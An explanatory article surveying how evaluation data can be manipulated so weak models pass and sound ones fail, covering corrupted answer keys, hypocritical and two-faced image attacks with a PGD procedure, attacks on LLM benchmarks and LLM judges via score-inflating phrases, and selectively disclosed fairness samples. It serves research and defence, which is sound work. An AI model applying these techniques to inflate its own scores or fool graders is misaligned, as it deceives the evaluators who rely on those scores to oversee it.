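# Manipulated evaluation data: how a weak model can be made to pass its tests and a sound model to fail them

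## What a test score shows, and how corrupted data changes it

Evaluation-data manipulation means deliberately changing a machine learning model's test so that the score misleads the people who rely on it. The manipulator may change the questions, the answers that count as correct, the choice of cases or the scoring, or may leak the test. This leaves the model itself unchanged, but it can make a poor model look fit for use and a good one look unfit. Careless labelling or a bug in a grading program can do the same damage by accident, and the score alone doesn't show whether the error was deliberate.

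People rely on test scores because of how neural networks are made. A programmer writes ordinary software rule by rule, and another programmer can read those rules. The developer of a neural network instead chooses a training procedure and supplies examples, and the procedure adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the outputs are mostly right. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, concludes that because nobody can read the finished network, people can detect an attack on it essentially only from its wrong behaviour. Testing is the main chance to see that behaviour before the model goes into use.

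### What the score is evidence of

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "legitimate". To build one, a developer gathers emails that people have already sorted and uses most of them as training data, the examples from which the model learns. She keeps the rest out of training as the test set, which she uses to estimate how the model will perform in practice. The correct answers for the test set are called the answer key. For a spam filter, the key is a column of labels. For a model that writes essays or software, it may instead contain reference answers, or test programs that run the model's code and check the output.

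Measured accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model's output matches the answer key. True accuracy is the share the model would get right of all the cases that will arise in use. Nobody can observe true accuracy, since most of those cases haven't occurred yet, so people estimate it from measured accuracy. The estimate is good only if the test examples represent the intended use, the answer key is right, and nobody has fitted the model to the test.

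Representing the intended use is difficult. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017; first published in a journal in 2014) note in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that the standard methods of estimating accuracy all assume stationarity, meaning that the data in use will follow the same distribution as the data the designer collected. Spammers break that assumption by rewriting their messages in response to the filter. Berghoff and colleagues describe an attacker who adds doctored pictures to the training data of a traffic-sign classifier, so that the model learns to read a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted through training data that appears only on inputs with a certain feature, the trigger. Ordinary test signs carry no sticky notes, so the model scores well on them. The score is correct for ordinary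 signs, but it does not measure how the model reads signs with the trigger.

If the answer key is wrong, the model loses a point for a correct answer or gains one for a mistake. Which happens more often depends on whether the errors are random or deliberate.

The remaining condition fails most plainly through contamination, when the training data contains test examples or close copies of them. A filter that has trained on the test emails can reproduce their labels without being able to sort new ones. (Older security papers use "contamination" for any tampering with data.) A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its items, by repeatedly adjusting the model, retesting it on the same items, and keeping whichever version scores best. For this reason, Berghoff and colleagues describe using a separate validation set for the repeated checks and saving the test set for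 the final measurement. Even then, they write that the test gives only "heuristic guarantees", meaning evidence of how the model will do on new inputs rather than a formal statement that it is correct or robust.

### Five points of corruption

The table lists the places where someone can corrupt an evaluation, and who is usually in a position to do it.

| Point | What changes | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
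| Inputs | The test items themselves, for instance the pixels of an image | Whoever collects, stores or passes on the items |
| Answer key | Labels, reference answers or test programs | Annotators and their employers, authors of automatic labelling routines, anyone who can write to the file |
| Selection | Which cases enter the test, or which results count | Whoever assembles the test, and the model provider where it supplies the cases |
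| Secrecy | Who sees the items or answers before the test | The test's authors, earlier test-takers, anyone who posts the items online |
| Scoring | How outputs turn into a score | Whoever runs the grading program, human raters and voters, and sometimes the model under test, if it can write to the grader's files |

The model provider, who built the model and wants it accepted, can often reach several of these points without breaking into anything. An outsider needs a way in, but modern supply chains offer many. Berghoff and colleagues describe developers who buy whole data sets abroad because collecting their own costs too much, and who rely on outside labellers. They recommend spot checks on labels and cryptographic protection of the files, but acknowledge that cryptography can only show that a data set has not changed in transit, not that the data were correct when they left the source.

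Changes to inputs can raise or lower a score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it after classifying the original correctly. If the change instead turns a model's mistake into a correct answer, the altered input is called a hypocritical example.

### False passes and false fails

A model is weak if its true performance falls below what its use requires, and sound if it meets that requirement. A false pass occurs when people accept a weak model because the evaluation was corrupt or wrong. A false fail occurs when they reject or distrust a sound model for the same reason.

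On a test of 1,000 emails with a pass mark of 95%, a filter needs 950 right answers. Suppose that on an honest test each filter scores exactly its true accuracy. The weak filter gets 900 right and should fail. A manipulator picks 50 of its 100 mistakes and changes the labels in the key to agree with the filter, or edits the emails until the filter gets them right. The filter now scores 950 and passes. The sound filter gets 970 right, 20 more than it needs. If the manipulator corrupts 21 of the items it got right, its score drops to 949 and it fails. The manipulator therefore has to corrupt 5% of the test to make the weak filter pass and 2.1% to make the sound one fail.

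Other points of corruption have other prices:

- **Deleting cases.** If the manipulator drops 53 emails that the weak filter gets wrong, it has 900 right out of 947, a shade over 95%. Deletion is a clumsy way to sink the sound filter, since it would take the removal of 401 correct answers.
- **Adding cases.** Another 22 emails that the sound filter gets wrong are enough to fail it (970 out of 1,022). To rescue the weak filter this way takes 1,000 easy ones.
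- **Leaking cases.** If half the test items reach the weak filter's training data, and it gets all of those right and 90% of the others, it scores 950.

The manipulator also needs to know more to produce a false pass by editing the answer key than to produce a false fail. For a false pass, she has to know which emails the weak filter gets wrong, and those are only one in ten. For a false fail, she can corrupt almost any of the test data, because the sound filter is right on 97 of every 100 emails.

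Evaluators often report a 95% confidence interval beside a score. The interval covers only sampling error, the chance involved in which 1,000 emails were tested, though readers may think it covers every kind of error. The usual approximation for the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of items. For 900 correct out of 1,000, the margin is about ±1.9 points, which gives an interval of 88.1% to 91.9%. A filter with 90% true accuracy would reach the pass mark by chance in fewer than one test in a million.

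None of this helps the evaluator who receives the corrupted test, because she never sees the 900. She sees 950 and computes an interval of about ±1.4 points around it, from 93.6% to 96.4%. The true figure of 90% lies well outside that interval, which is also narrower than the one she would get from the true score, since the formula gives smaller margins to scores nearer 100%. A bigger test makes the problem worse, because the margin shrinks around the same wrong number. With 10,000 emails and the same 5% corrupted, it is about ±0.4 points.

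### Random errors in the key

Suppose instead that nobody is cheating, but tired annotators have flipped a share e of the labels in a two-class key at random. Let a be the model's accuracy against the correct labels. The model earns a point in two situations: it is right and the label is right, which happens in a share a(1 − e) of cases, or it is wrong and the label is wrong too, which happens in a share (1 − a)e. With only two classes, a flipped label always agrees with a mistaken model. Measured accuracy is therefore

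a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

At e = 10%, the weak filter scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the sound filter scores 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 87.6%. Both scores fall, and the gap between them shrinks from 7 points to 5.6. The formula rearranges to e + a(1 − 2e), so random errors multiply every gap between models by 1 − 2e. At e = 50%, the key is random, so every model scores 50%.

Fifty chosen errors in the answer key are enough for the weak filter to pass, but 100 random ones leave it further from passing than before. About 90 of the 100 land on emails it had right and about 10 on emails it had wrong, for a net loss of 80. Random errors in a two-class key lower the expected score of any model that is right more than half the time, so they cause false fails. At a 10% error rate, even a flawless filter would be expected to score 90%, so a pass mark of 95% would fail every sound model, barring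 luck. Accidental errors can fail a sound model almost as easily as deliberate ones, since 22 or 23 random flips lower the sound filter's score as much, on average, as 21 chosen ones.

An evaluator who knows the error rate e can correct the score for random label errors by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e. For the weak filter, (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 recovers the score of 90%. This correction doesn't work when someone has chosen which labels to corrupt. If the evaluator knows only that 5% of the labels are wrong, the score on correct labels could be up to 5 points higher or lower than the one she measured.

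The formula assumes that errors in the key are independent of the model's errors, which will often be false. Ambiguous emails are hard for both people and models to classify, and a model that learned from the same annotators may have picked up their habits. When the model makes the same mistakes as the key, they are counted as correct, and the score can exceed true accuracy. Wrong labels are common enough for this to matter in practice. Berghoff and colleagues cite work that puts them as high as 30% in some data sets.

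### Where taxonomies of attacks place test data

Security researchers have long studied people who tamper with a model's data, but they have mostly named related problems rather than the manipulation of evaluation data itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) sorts attacks first by the attacker's influence. Causative attacks alter the training data and thereby the model, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and probe the finished model or send it crafted inputs.

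Both kinds of attack can be used against spam filters. In a causative "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails containing a very large number of different words. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks the victim's legitimate mail. Spammers carry out an exploratory attack whenever they disguise the telltale words in a message or add innocent ones.

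This scheme does include evaluation data. Huang and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the evaluation data. The defender then trains the model, and an evaluator compares its predictions with the true labels. The attacker's only goal is to make the predictions poor, and the evaluator's labels are always correct, so the game doesn't cover someone who alters those labels or wants a bad model to look good.

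Biggio and colleagues keep the same split, and a footnote in their paper shows how the gap could go unnoticed. They use "testing data" both for the examples a designer sets aside to measure accuracy and for the inputs a classifier processes in operation, and leave the reader to tell which from context. The ambiguity doesn't matter when the concern is a spammer, but it blurs two kinds of harm. A manipulated email in operation produces one wrong decision, while one in the test set distorts the evidence for every decision that follows. They propose that designers build test sets containing simulated attacks to find weaknesses before an attacker does, which presumes that the person building the test set wants to find those weaknesses.

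The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy meant to give the field a common vocabulary. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), briefly mentions that attacks cover every phase of a model's life, including testing, but it describes no attack on pre-deployment test data. It notes that developers usually validate and test a model before deploying it, but like most of the literature, it divides attacks into those at the training stage and those at the deployment stage.

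Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive models. One is called "testing data control", but it means adding perturbations to inputs "at model deployment time". Another concerns labels, but only those of training samples. None of the four capabilities listed for generative models, such as chatbots, involves test data. The index of attack types has no entry for a corrupted test set or answer key either. NIST's web page for the publication notes an unspecified error on the first page of that index, but the capability definitions and the glossary also suggest that the publication does not cover this kind of attack.

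There are fair reasons for the omission. Vassilev and colleagues say that their terminology is not exhaustive, and they leave attacks that resemble ordinary computer intrusion to other taxonomies. Breaking into a server to edit a file of labels arguably belongs in one of those. Their definition of an integrity violation also all but rules out the false pass, because it requires interference that forces the system to misperform, and in a false pass the system performs as it did before.

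The omission matters because defences against the attacks the taxonomy does name depend on uncorrupted test data. Vassilev and colleagues write that people can usually detect crude poisoning (corrupting training data to wreck a model's overall performance) by watching standard measures such as accuracy. One cleaning method they describe removes a training example if adding it lowers accuracy. If the test's answer key were corrupted, the same method could remove good examples and keep poisoned ones. Berghoff and colleagues come closest to addressing the omission when they suggest using training and test data certified by a trustworthy party as one protection against poisoning. However, their list of threats at the testing stage includes spurious correlations and badly built test sets but not deliberate attacks.

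The taxonomies all seem to describe an attacker who wants the model to fail its owner. But a false pass more often benefits the owner, who may have written the test, chosen the cases and run the grader.

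## Altering test images so that a failing classifier passes

*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who changes test images, by amounts too small for people to notice, until a weak classifier gets them right. This "false friend" leaves the model and the correct labels unchanged. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2022, Tao and colleagues say they are the first to point out that someone could hide a model's mistakes this way during an evaluation. The claim seems fair, given the gap in the older taxonomies.

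### How an attacker finds the right changes

Let x be an image written as a list of pixel values, let y be its correct label, and let f(x) be the label the model gives it. The attacker alters x to produce an image x′ whose distance from x, ‖x′ − x‖, does not exceed a limit ε.

- In an adversarial example, f(x) = y but f(x′) ≠ y.
- In a hypocritical example, f(x) ≠ y but f(x′) = y.

Both definitions assume that a change of at most ε does not change the correct answer, so a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) and set ε to 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

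Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 3,072 values. Changing one value by 8 levels would have almost no effect on the model's output, but changing all of them at once, each in the direction that favours the desired answer, can change the model's answer.

To find those directions, the attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD). A classifier assigns a probability to every class. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct one, so the loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it gives the correct class little chance. The attacker then does the following:

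1. She adds a small random change, within the limit, to every pixel value.
2. She runs the image through the model and computes the gradient of the loss, which tells her, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. She moves every value by 2 levels, a quarter of the limit, in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 levels from where it started, she pulls it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
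5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 until she has taken 20 steps.

A pixel value that started at 120 can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. To make an adversarial example, she runs the same program but moves the values in the direction that raises the loss.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) help to explain why this works so well when they point out in *Unadversarial Examples* that anyone with precise control over every pixel could simply write the correct label into the image. An attacker using PGD does something close to that, adding a hint that the model picks up and people overlook.

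### Five models, four of them useless

To produce several kinds of weak model, Tao and colleagues damaged the training data in different ways and trained the same networks on each version. The table shows their results for WideResNet-28-10, a large image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Model | What it learned from | Clean images | Adversarial images | Hypocritical images |
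|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing: its internal numbers are still at their random starting values | 10.06% | 0.34% | 40.64% |
| Noise | Random pixels in place of every image, with the labels kept | 11.35% | 0.02% | 98.42% |
| Mislabeling | Real images with random labels | 10.21% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Poisoning | Images altered to mislead training, with correct labels | 10.42% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
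| Quality | Clean images with correct labels | 95.41% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

To make the poisoned images, Tao and colleagues used PGD to push each training image towards a different class until an ordinary trained model mistook it for that class. They kept the original, correct labels, so a person checking them would find nothing wrong. But a network trained on these images learns to associate faint traces of one class with the label of another.

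The model trained on random labels has learned nothing useful about telling cats from ships. It goes from 10.21% to 100%, a false pass under any pass mark. The model trained on clean data goes from 95.41% to 0% when the attacker reverses the direction of her steps, which is a false fail if its use requires, say, 95%. (Researchers also run adversarial tests openly, to find out how fragile a model is, and then 0% is a correct and useful result. It misleads only when the evaluator believes she is looking at ordinary images.)

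On hypocritical images, the best model and three of the four useless ones score within two points of each other, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from the test about which model to use. The usual margin of error doesn't help either, because the formula gives a margin of exactly zero at a score of 0% or 100%.

The attack also worked on other networks and data, though less reliably on untrained models. The accuracy of an untrained multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, rose from 8.56% to 99.56%. An untrained VGG-16, a deeper network, reached 57.25% on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of more than 26 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an untrained ResNet-18 rose only from 0.49% to 4.50%, while the same network trained on random labels rose from 0.48% to 99.99%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the badly scaled starting values of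 an untrained network may explain the difference.

In the paper's example, a factory demands 99.9% accuracy. None of the five ResNet-18 models meets this on clean CIFAR-10 images, including the one trained on clean data, which scores 94.4%. On hypocritical images, three of the five score 100% and pass. For the clean-data model, the attacker would need to alter only about 550 of the 10,000 images. She can stop once the model passes, since a perfect score might look suspicious.

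Tao and colleagues point out that the attack also defeats the usual check for crude poisoning, which is to look for low test accuracy. Their poisoned ResNet-18 scores 11.1% on clean images, which is low enough for anyone to notice, but 100% on hypocritical ones.

### How many mistakes can be hidden

To measure the threat, Tao and colleagues define hypocritical risk as the share of examples that an attacker can get the model to classify correctly by changing them within the limit. As an expectation over the data distribution D, it is

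R_hyp(f, D) = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x′) = y) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This number counts every example the model already gets right, because the attacker can leave those alone. A sound model would therefore have a high hypocritical risk just for being accurate. The more informative number is the risk on the model's mistakes only, written R_hyp(f, D⁻), which is the share of mistakes that the attacker can conceal. Theorem 4.4 of the paper connects the two:

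R_hyp(f, D) = 1 − (1 − R_hyp(f, D⁻)) × R_nat(f, D)

Here R_nat is the ordinary error rate on clean data. The theorem follows from simple counting, because the only errors left after the attack are those the attacker could not fix.

The theorem lets readers judge a defence from its published accuracies. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images with PGD during training and teaches the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Tao and colleagues call the standard version PGD-AT. A ResNet-18 trained this way on clean CIFAR-10 data scores 84.08% on clean images, so its error rate is 15.92%. On hypocritical images it scores 96.92%, which lowers the error rate to 3.08%. Dividing 3.08 by 15.92 gives 0.193, the share of mistakes that remain visible. The attacker has hidden the other 81%, or about 1,284 of 1,592 mistakes.

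There was no strong reason to expect PGD-AT to do better. It trains against attacks that turn right answers into wrong ones, and Tao and colleagues show (Theorem 4.3) that adversarial risk, the quantity PGD-AT is meant to reduce, has no term for mistakes that an attacker could correct. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, penalises any change in the model's output when the image changes slightly, including a change from wrong to right. Tao and colleagues also designed THRM, which specifically penalises changes in the model's output on hypocritical images, so that the model keeps its mistakes and an evaluator can see them.

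The last defence they tried is a differently built network, the ℓ∞-dist net, which computes a score for each class and picks the highest. By construction, if no pixel value changes by more than ε, no class score changes by more than ε. If the correct class trails the winning class by at least 2ε, it cannot overtake even when its own score rises by ε and the winner's falls by ε. This guarantees that no attack within the limit can conceal the mistake, which PGD cannot do because it shows only what one attack achieved.

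The table compares the defences on CIFAR-10. The first four rows are ResNet-18 networks, and all five models were trained on clean data. The penalty has weight λ during training.

| Defence | Clean | Adversarial | Hypocritical | Mistakes concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100% |
| PGD-AT | 84.08% | 51.98% | 96.92% | 80.7% |
| TRADES (λ = 6) | 81.05% | 53.32% | 95.17% | 74.5% |
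| THRM (λ = 40) | 81.19% | 40.80% | 94.18% | 69.1% |
| ℓ∞-dist net | 56.66% | 37.24% | 77.06% | 47.1% (at most 62.8%) |

At nearly equal clean accuracy, an attacker can hide fewer mistakes under THRM than under TRADES, but THRM gives less protection against adversarial examples. Increasing the penalty weight λ reduces the share of mistakes that can be hidden but lowers clean accuracy. With λ at 100, the attacker can hide 46.3% of the mistakes under THRM, and clean accuracy falls to 73.65%. With λ at 60, TRADES reduces the share to a similar 44.64%, with clean accuracy of 69.24%.

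Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable. Tao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every input "positive". Altering the input can't hide its mistakes, because its output never changes, but it is wrong far more often than a classifier that uses the input.

Tao and colleagues write that "nearly half" of the ℓ∞-dist net's errors are guaranteed to stay visible. Their own bound guarantees only about 37%, because it does not rule out an attack that conceals 62.8% of the errors. The "nearly half" figure fits better with what PGD achieved, and a stronger attack might conceal more.

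The choice of attack can decide whether a model close to the pass mark passes. With PGD, the PGD-AT and TRADES models reach the 95% pass mark used earlier for the spam filters, but the THRM model falls just short at 94.18%. When Tao and colleagues instead ran 100 steps of another well-known attack, C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner), the THRM model scored 95.13%. All three models would then pass, although their clean accuracies are between 81% and 84%.

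Attackers can more easily push a misclassified image to its correct class than to an arbitrary wrong one. The gap is large for adversarially trained models on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A plausible reason is that a model that misclassifies a picture of a horse still gives "horse" a higher score than most other classes. If so, anyone who relies on experiments with ordinary targeted attacks will underestimate the risk of a false pass.

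A more basic problem with all these defences is that the developer has to build them into the model, and a developer who plans to doctor the test images has no reason to train with THRM first. The defences also depend on clean training data. Tao, Feng and other colleagues later applied hypocritical changes to the training set instead of the test set, and *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports that these changes can break the protection adversarial training normally provides.

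### Can an evaluator catch it by attacking the images herself?

An evaluator who suspects doctored images could run her own adversarial attack on each one and count only the images that the model still classifies correctly. Researchers call this score robust accuracy, or robustness. Tao and colleagues raised this possibility but noted that it sets a different requirement, which a false friend might also learn to fake. They left open whether one could.

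*On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-faced Attacks* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) studies how altered test images can make a model look more robust than it is. The attacker looks for a change δ to an image such that the model stays correct even after the evaluator adds the most damaging change t they can find. To do this, the attacker alternates between two PGD searches, one to find the most harmful t and one to adjust δ to reduce the loss under that t. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT, measured robustness on CIFAR-10 rises from 51.72% to 82.81%. Hypocritical images, which the attacker makes without optimizing for robustness, already raise it to 78.58%.

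Zhou and colleagues then tested eight models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The models' true robustness ranged from 46.87% to 68.59%. On two-faced images it ranged from 81.71% to 90.16%, and the model with the highest true robustness dropped to third place. Zhou and colleagues also tried four other checking methods on the PGD-AT model, and all four gave falsely high results. Under FAB, for example, robustness rose from 48.60% to 77.39%. Two of the four methods come from the paper that introduced AutoAttack, a set of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool for such measurements.

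The evaluator's check is more useful than it appears from these numbers, though. Zhou and colleagues observe that if the model gets the original image wrong, no two-faced change can make it truly robust. The evaluator may change the image by as much as the attacker did, so she can restore the original, which the model then gets wrong. With a thorough enough search, the robustness she measures therefore cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the original images. The model trained on random labels could not score much above 10%. The attacker can still make correct but fragile answers look robust.

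Ordinary models do badly on this check even when they are sound. The clean-data WideResNet, with 95.41% accuracy, has a robustness of 0%. An evaluator who demanded high robustness for every use would reject nearly every model trained without adversarial training. For the same reason, an ordinary model is hard to pass off as robust. Zhou and colleagues tested a normally trained ResNet-18 under a limit on the total change to the image, and two-faced images raised its robustness from 0.08% to only 17.38%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores 69.85% under the same limit without two-faced images.

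Among the adversarially trained models, the more robust ones tended to be more exposed to two-faced attacks. Zhou and colleagues reduced the exposure by training against larger changes than the test allows (12/255 to 20/255 instead of 8/255), but a good deal remained.

Robustness scores can also mislead when nobody has manipulated them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticizes comparisons that use mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computing. When an attack fails because it is weak or badly written, the evaluator wrongly concludes that the model is robust.

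### What the attacker has to know and reach

Tao and colleagues wanted to show the worst case, so they gave their attacker full access to the trained model, including its weights. She computes a separate change for every test image. She also needs the correct labels and must be able to replace the images before the evaluator runs the test.

A model provider already has the first of these, and if it also supplies the test images, it has everything the attack requires. It may not need the attack, since a provider that chooses the test images can often leave out the ones its model gets wrong. If the evaluator takes her own photographs and keeps them private, the attack is impossible without a break-in. Who controls the test data therefore matters more here than any of the trained defences. Anyone with an untouched copy of the images could expose the attack by subtracting one set from the other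 to see the changes. This safeguard protects a public benchmark such as CIFAR-10 better than a newly collected test set with no trusted original.

Tao and colleagues provide less support for one of their scenarios, in which a malicious user plants altered images on the internet, where many people collect test images. Such a user would have to alter the images without access to the model, which might not even exist yet. Tao and colleagues did not test whether hypocritical examples made without access to a model would work on it.

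Zhou and colleagues tested whether two-faced images made with one network also work on another. Images made with a ResNet-18 raised the measured robustness of a WideResNet from 53.91% to 74.89%, about two-thirds of the gain from images made with the WideResNet itself (85.93%). The images worked less well on a very different network. Those made with the other networks raised the measured robustness of a multilayer perceptron from 27.51% to at most 32.82%. All of these models were adversarially trained on the same data set, so the result suggests that the attack may work for someone who has a similar model, but it is weak evidence about models trained in the ordinary way.

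An attacker might also avoid computing a separate change for each image. *Amicable Aid* (2021) describes "universal" perturbations, single patterns that improve classification across many images. Effective ones are possible if the developer shapes the model for them during training, which a dishonest provider can do but an outsider can't.

Tao and colleagues imagine an attack on a road test for self-driving cars. In Beijing, these cars have to pass a test on designated routes to get a permit. An attacker could dress as a road cleaner and make small changes to a stop sign on the route. The researchers didn't alter any signs themselves. Doing so would be much harder than editing a file, because the attacker doesn't control the light, distance, angle or camera.

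The best evidence that altering test images could make a failing classifier pass comes from research with a harmless aim. Salman and colleagues wanted to design objects that computer vision systems recognise easily, such as a landing pad that a drone can find in fog. They designed a patch for each class of object by repeatedly pasting it at random positions and angles onto training images of that class and adjusting its colours to lower the model's loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a patch covering a twentieth of the picture raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.3%. Patches of the same size still added 31.7 points on average when the pictures were degraded with 15 kinds of corruption that the patches had not been designed for. In a flight simulator, specially textured vehicles were easier to recognise in snow and fog. Salman and colleagues also printed patches, put them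 on household objects and photographed them, and they report that the patches still improved recognition.

So an attacker can probably alter a physical test route in a weak model's favour. These patches are plainly visible, however, and someone might well notice a strange coloured square on a stop sign. But the attacker needs less information than in the digital version, because she has to know the model and the kind of object on the route but not the exact images that the car's camera will record.

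A helpful patch counts as manipulation if it is present in the test but missing when the system is used. Testing a drone on a patterned landing pad measures the right thing if the pad keeps its pattern for as long as drones land on it. The drone gets a false pass if someone paints the pad for the test and every other pad is plain grey.

### Language models

Attacks on tests of language models have mostly tried to lower a score by rewriting questions or raise one by fooling the grader. *MedFuzz* (2024) takes the first approach. One language model, the attacker, rewrites a question from a medical benchmark to make another model, the target, answer incorrectly. The attacker is given the correct answer and told not to change it. After each attempt, it uses the target's reasoning to write a new version, while the target receives only a single question each time. *MedFuzz* does this to test whether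 good exam results hold up when a question breaks the assumptions behind the exam. If someone put the same rewritten questions into a test without disclosing it, a sound model would wrongly fail.

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. A small enough change to a photograph doesn't change what it shows, but adding one symptom to a patient's history can change the correct diagnosis. The answer key for rewritten questions is only as reliable as the attacking model's judgment that the original answers are still correct, so someone has to check it.

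*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more targeted attack. The attacker rewrites multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, so that one chosen model gets them wrong while two others do as well as before. The experiments cover 285 questions, a small part of the benchmark, to limit the computation required. Such an attack would suit a competitor, because people would probably blame the model if only its score fell, whereas they would suspect the test if every model's score fell at once.

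To raise a score, attackers have targeted the "judge", a language model that grades other models' answers. Raina (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found short phrases that inflate the grade of whatever text they follow. An attacker can find such a phrase using her own judge and then use it on one she has never seen. In some cases, the second judge gave the maximum grade regardless of the text. Judges were much harder to fool when they compared two answers than when they graded one alone. A person could notice a phrase added to the end of an answer, but the attack in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires no editing of the answers. The attacker trains a generator to write a preamble for the model under test, which then composes answers that earn higher grades.

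## Choosing which cases to disclose so that a biased model looks fair

A company can mislead people about its model without altering any test item or answer, by choosing which cases they see. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, study a decision-maker, such as a lender, that publishes some of its past cases as evidence that it treats two groups of people alike. The lender can plausibly justify withholding the rest because its records are confidential. Every published case is real and shows the lender's actual decision, but the lender selects the cases so that they don't reveal its bias.

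The measure of fairness here is demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive decisions to both groups at the same rate. If y = 1 stands for a positive decision and s for the group a person belongs to, the gap is

DP = |P(y = 1 | s = 1) − P(y = 1 | s = 0)|

A gap of zero means perfect parity. The measure doesn't depend on whether the decisions were right, so it can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out. It appeals to auditors because they need to know only each person's group and the decision they received.

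Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, with 500 applicants in each, and publishes 200 cases.

| Cases | A approved | A refused | B approved | B refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 350 | 150 | 250 | 250 | 20 points |
| 200 at random (on average) | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 20 points |
| 200 chosen by the lender | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

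The lender's sample differs from the average random sample by only 20 substitutions. In group A, ten refused applicants replace ten approved ones, and the reverse happens in group B.

### Making the selection hard to spot

The lender could fill each of the four quotas at random, a method called case-control sampling. But refused applicants tend to be poorer, so the published cases would make group A look poorer than it is and group B richer. An auditor who knows roughly what the two groups earn might notice.

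Fukuchi and colleagues therefore look for the sample that meets the quotas while resembling the full data as closely as possible. They measure resemblance by the Wasserstein distance. If one distribution is a set of piles of earth and the other is the shape the piles should take, the Wasserstein distance is the least work that will turn the first into the second, where work means the amount of earth times the distance it travels. With N cases in all and K to publish, an honest lender would publish each case with probability ν = K/N. The dishonest lender looks for other probabilities μ that solve

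minimize W(μ, ν), subject to Σ μᵢ = k(s, y) for each group s and decision y

where the sum runs over the cases in that group with that decision, and k(s, y) is the quota, 60 or 40 in the example.

A computer can solve this exactly as a minimum-cost flow problem, the kind that planners use to route goods through a network as cheaply as possible:

1. A source sends out K units, divided among four junctions according to the quotas.
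2. Each junction passes its units on to the cases of its kind. No case can take more than one unit, so the lender never publishes anyone twice.
3. Each of these cases passes on what it received to any cases in the full data, at a cost per unit equal to the squared distance between the two cases' features.
4. Every case in the full data must end up with K/N units, its share in an honest sample.

The lender publishes each case with a probability equal to the amount that reaches it in step 2. The calculation takes seconds for a few thousand cases but becomes impractical at around 10,000, so for a larger data set Fukuchi and colleagues solved it on 30 random subsets of 4,000 cases and averaged the results.

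In the first experiment, income runs from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone in group A with an income above 0.3 and anyone in group B with an income above 0.5. The table shows the resulting approval rates. The smallest change to the data that makes group B's approval rate look higher is to leave out refused applicants just below 0.5 and include more approved ones just above it. To make group A's rate look lower, the lender leaves out approved applicants just above 0.3. Many of the omitted people have incomes between 0.3 and 0.5, where the lender approves group A and refuses group B, so their cases would have been the best evidence of bias.

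### How often an auditor noticed

The auditor in this experiment has her own random sample of 200 applicants, with their incomes and groups but not the lender's decisions. She compares it with the lender's 200 cases using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which raises an alarm if the shares of the two samples at or below any income level differ too much. She runs the test on all applicants and on each group separately, with a threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when both samples are drawn honestly.

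Over 100 repetitions, both ways of choosing cases brought the gap below 0.1. When the lender aimed for an approval rate of 60% in each group, all three tests rejected the stealthy sample about 5% of the time, so the auditor accused the cheating lender about as often as she would an honest one. The within-group tests rejected the case-control sample more often.

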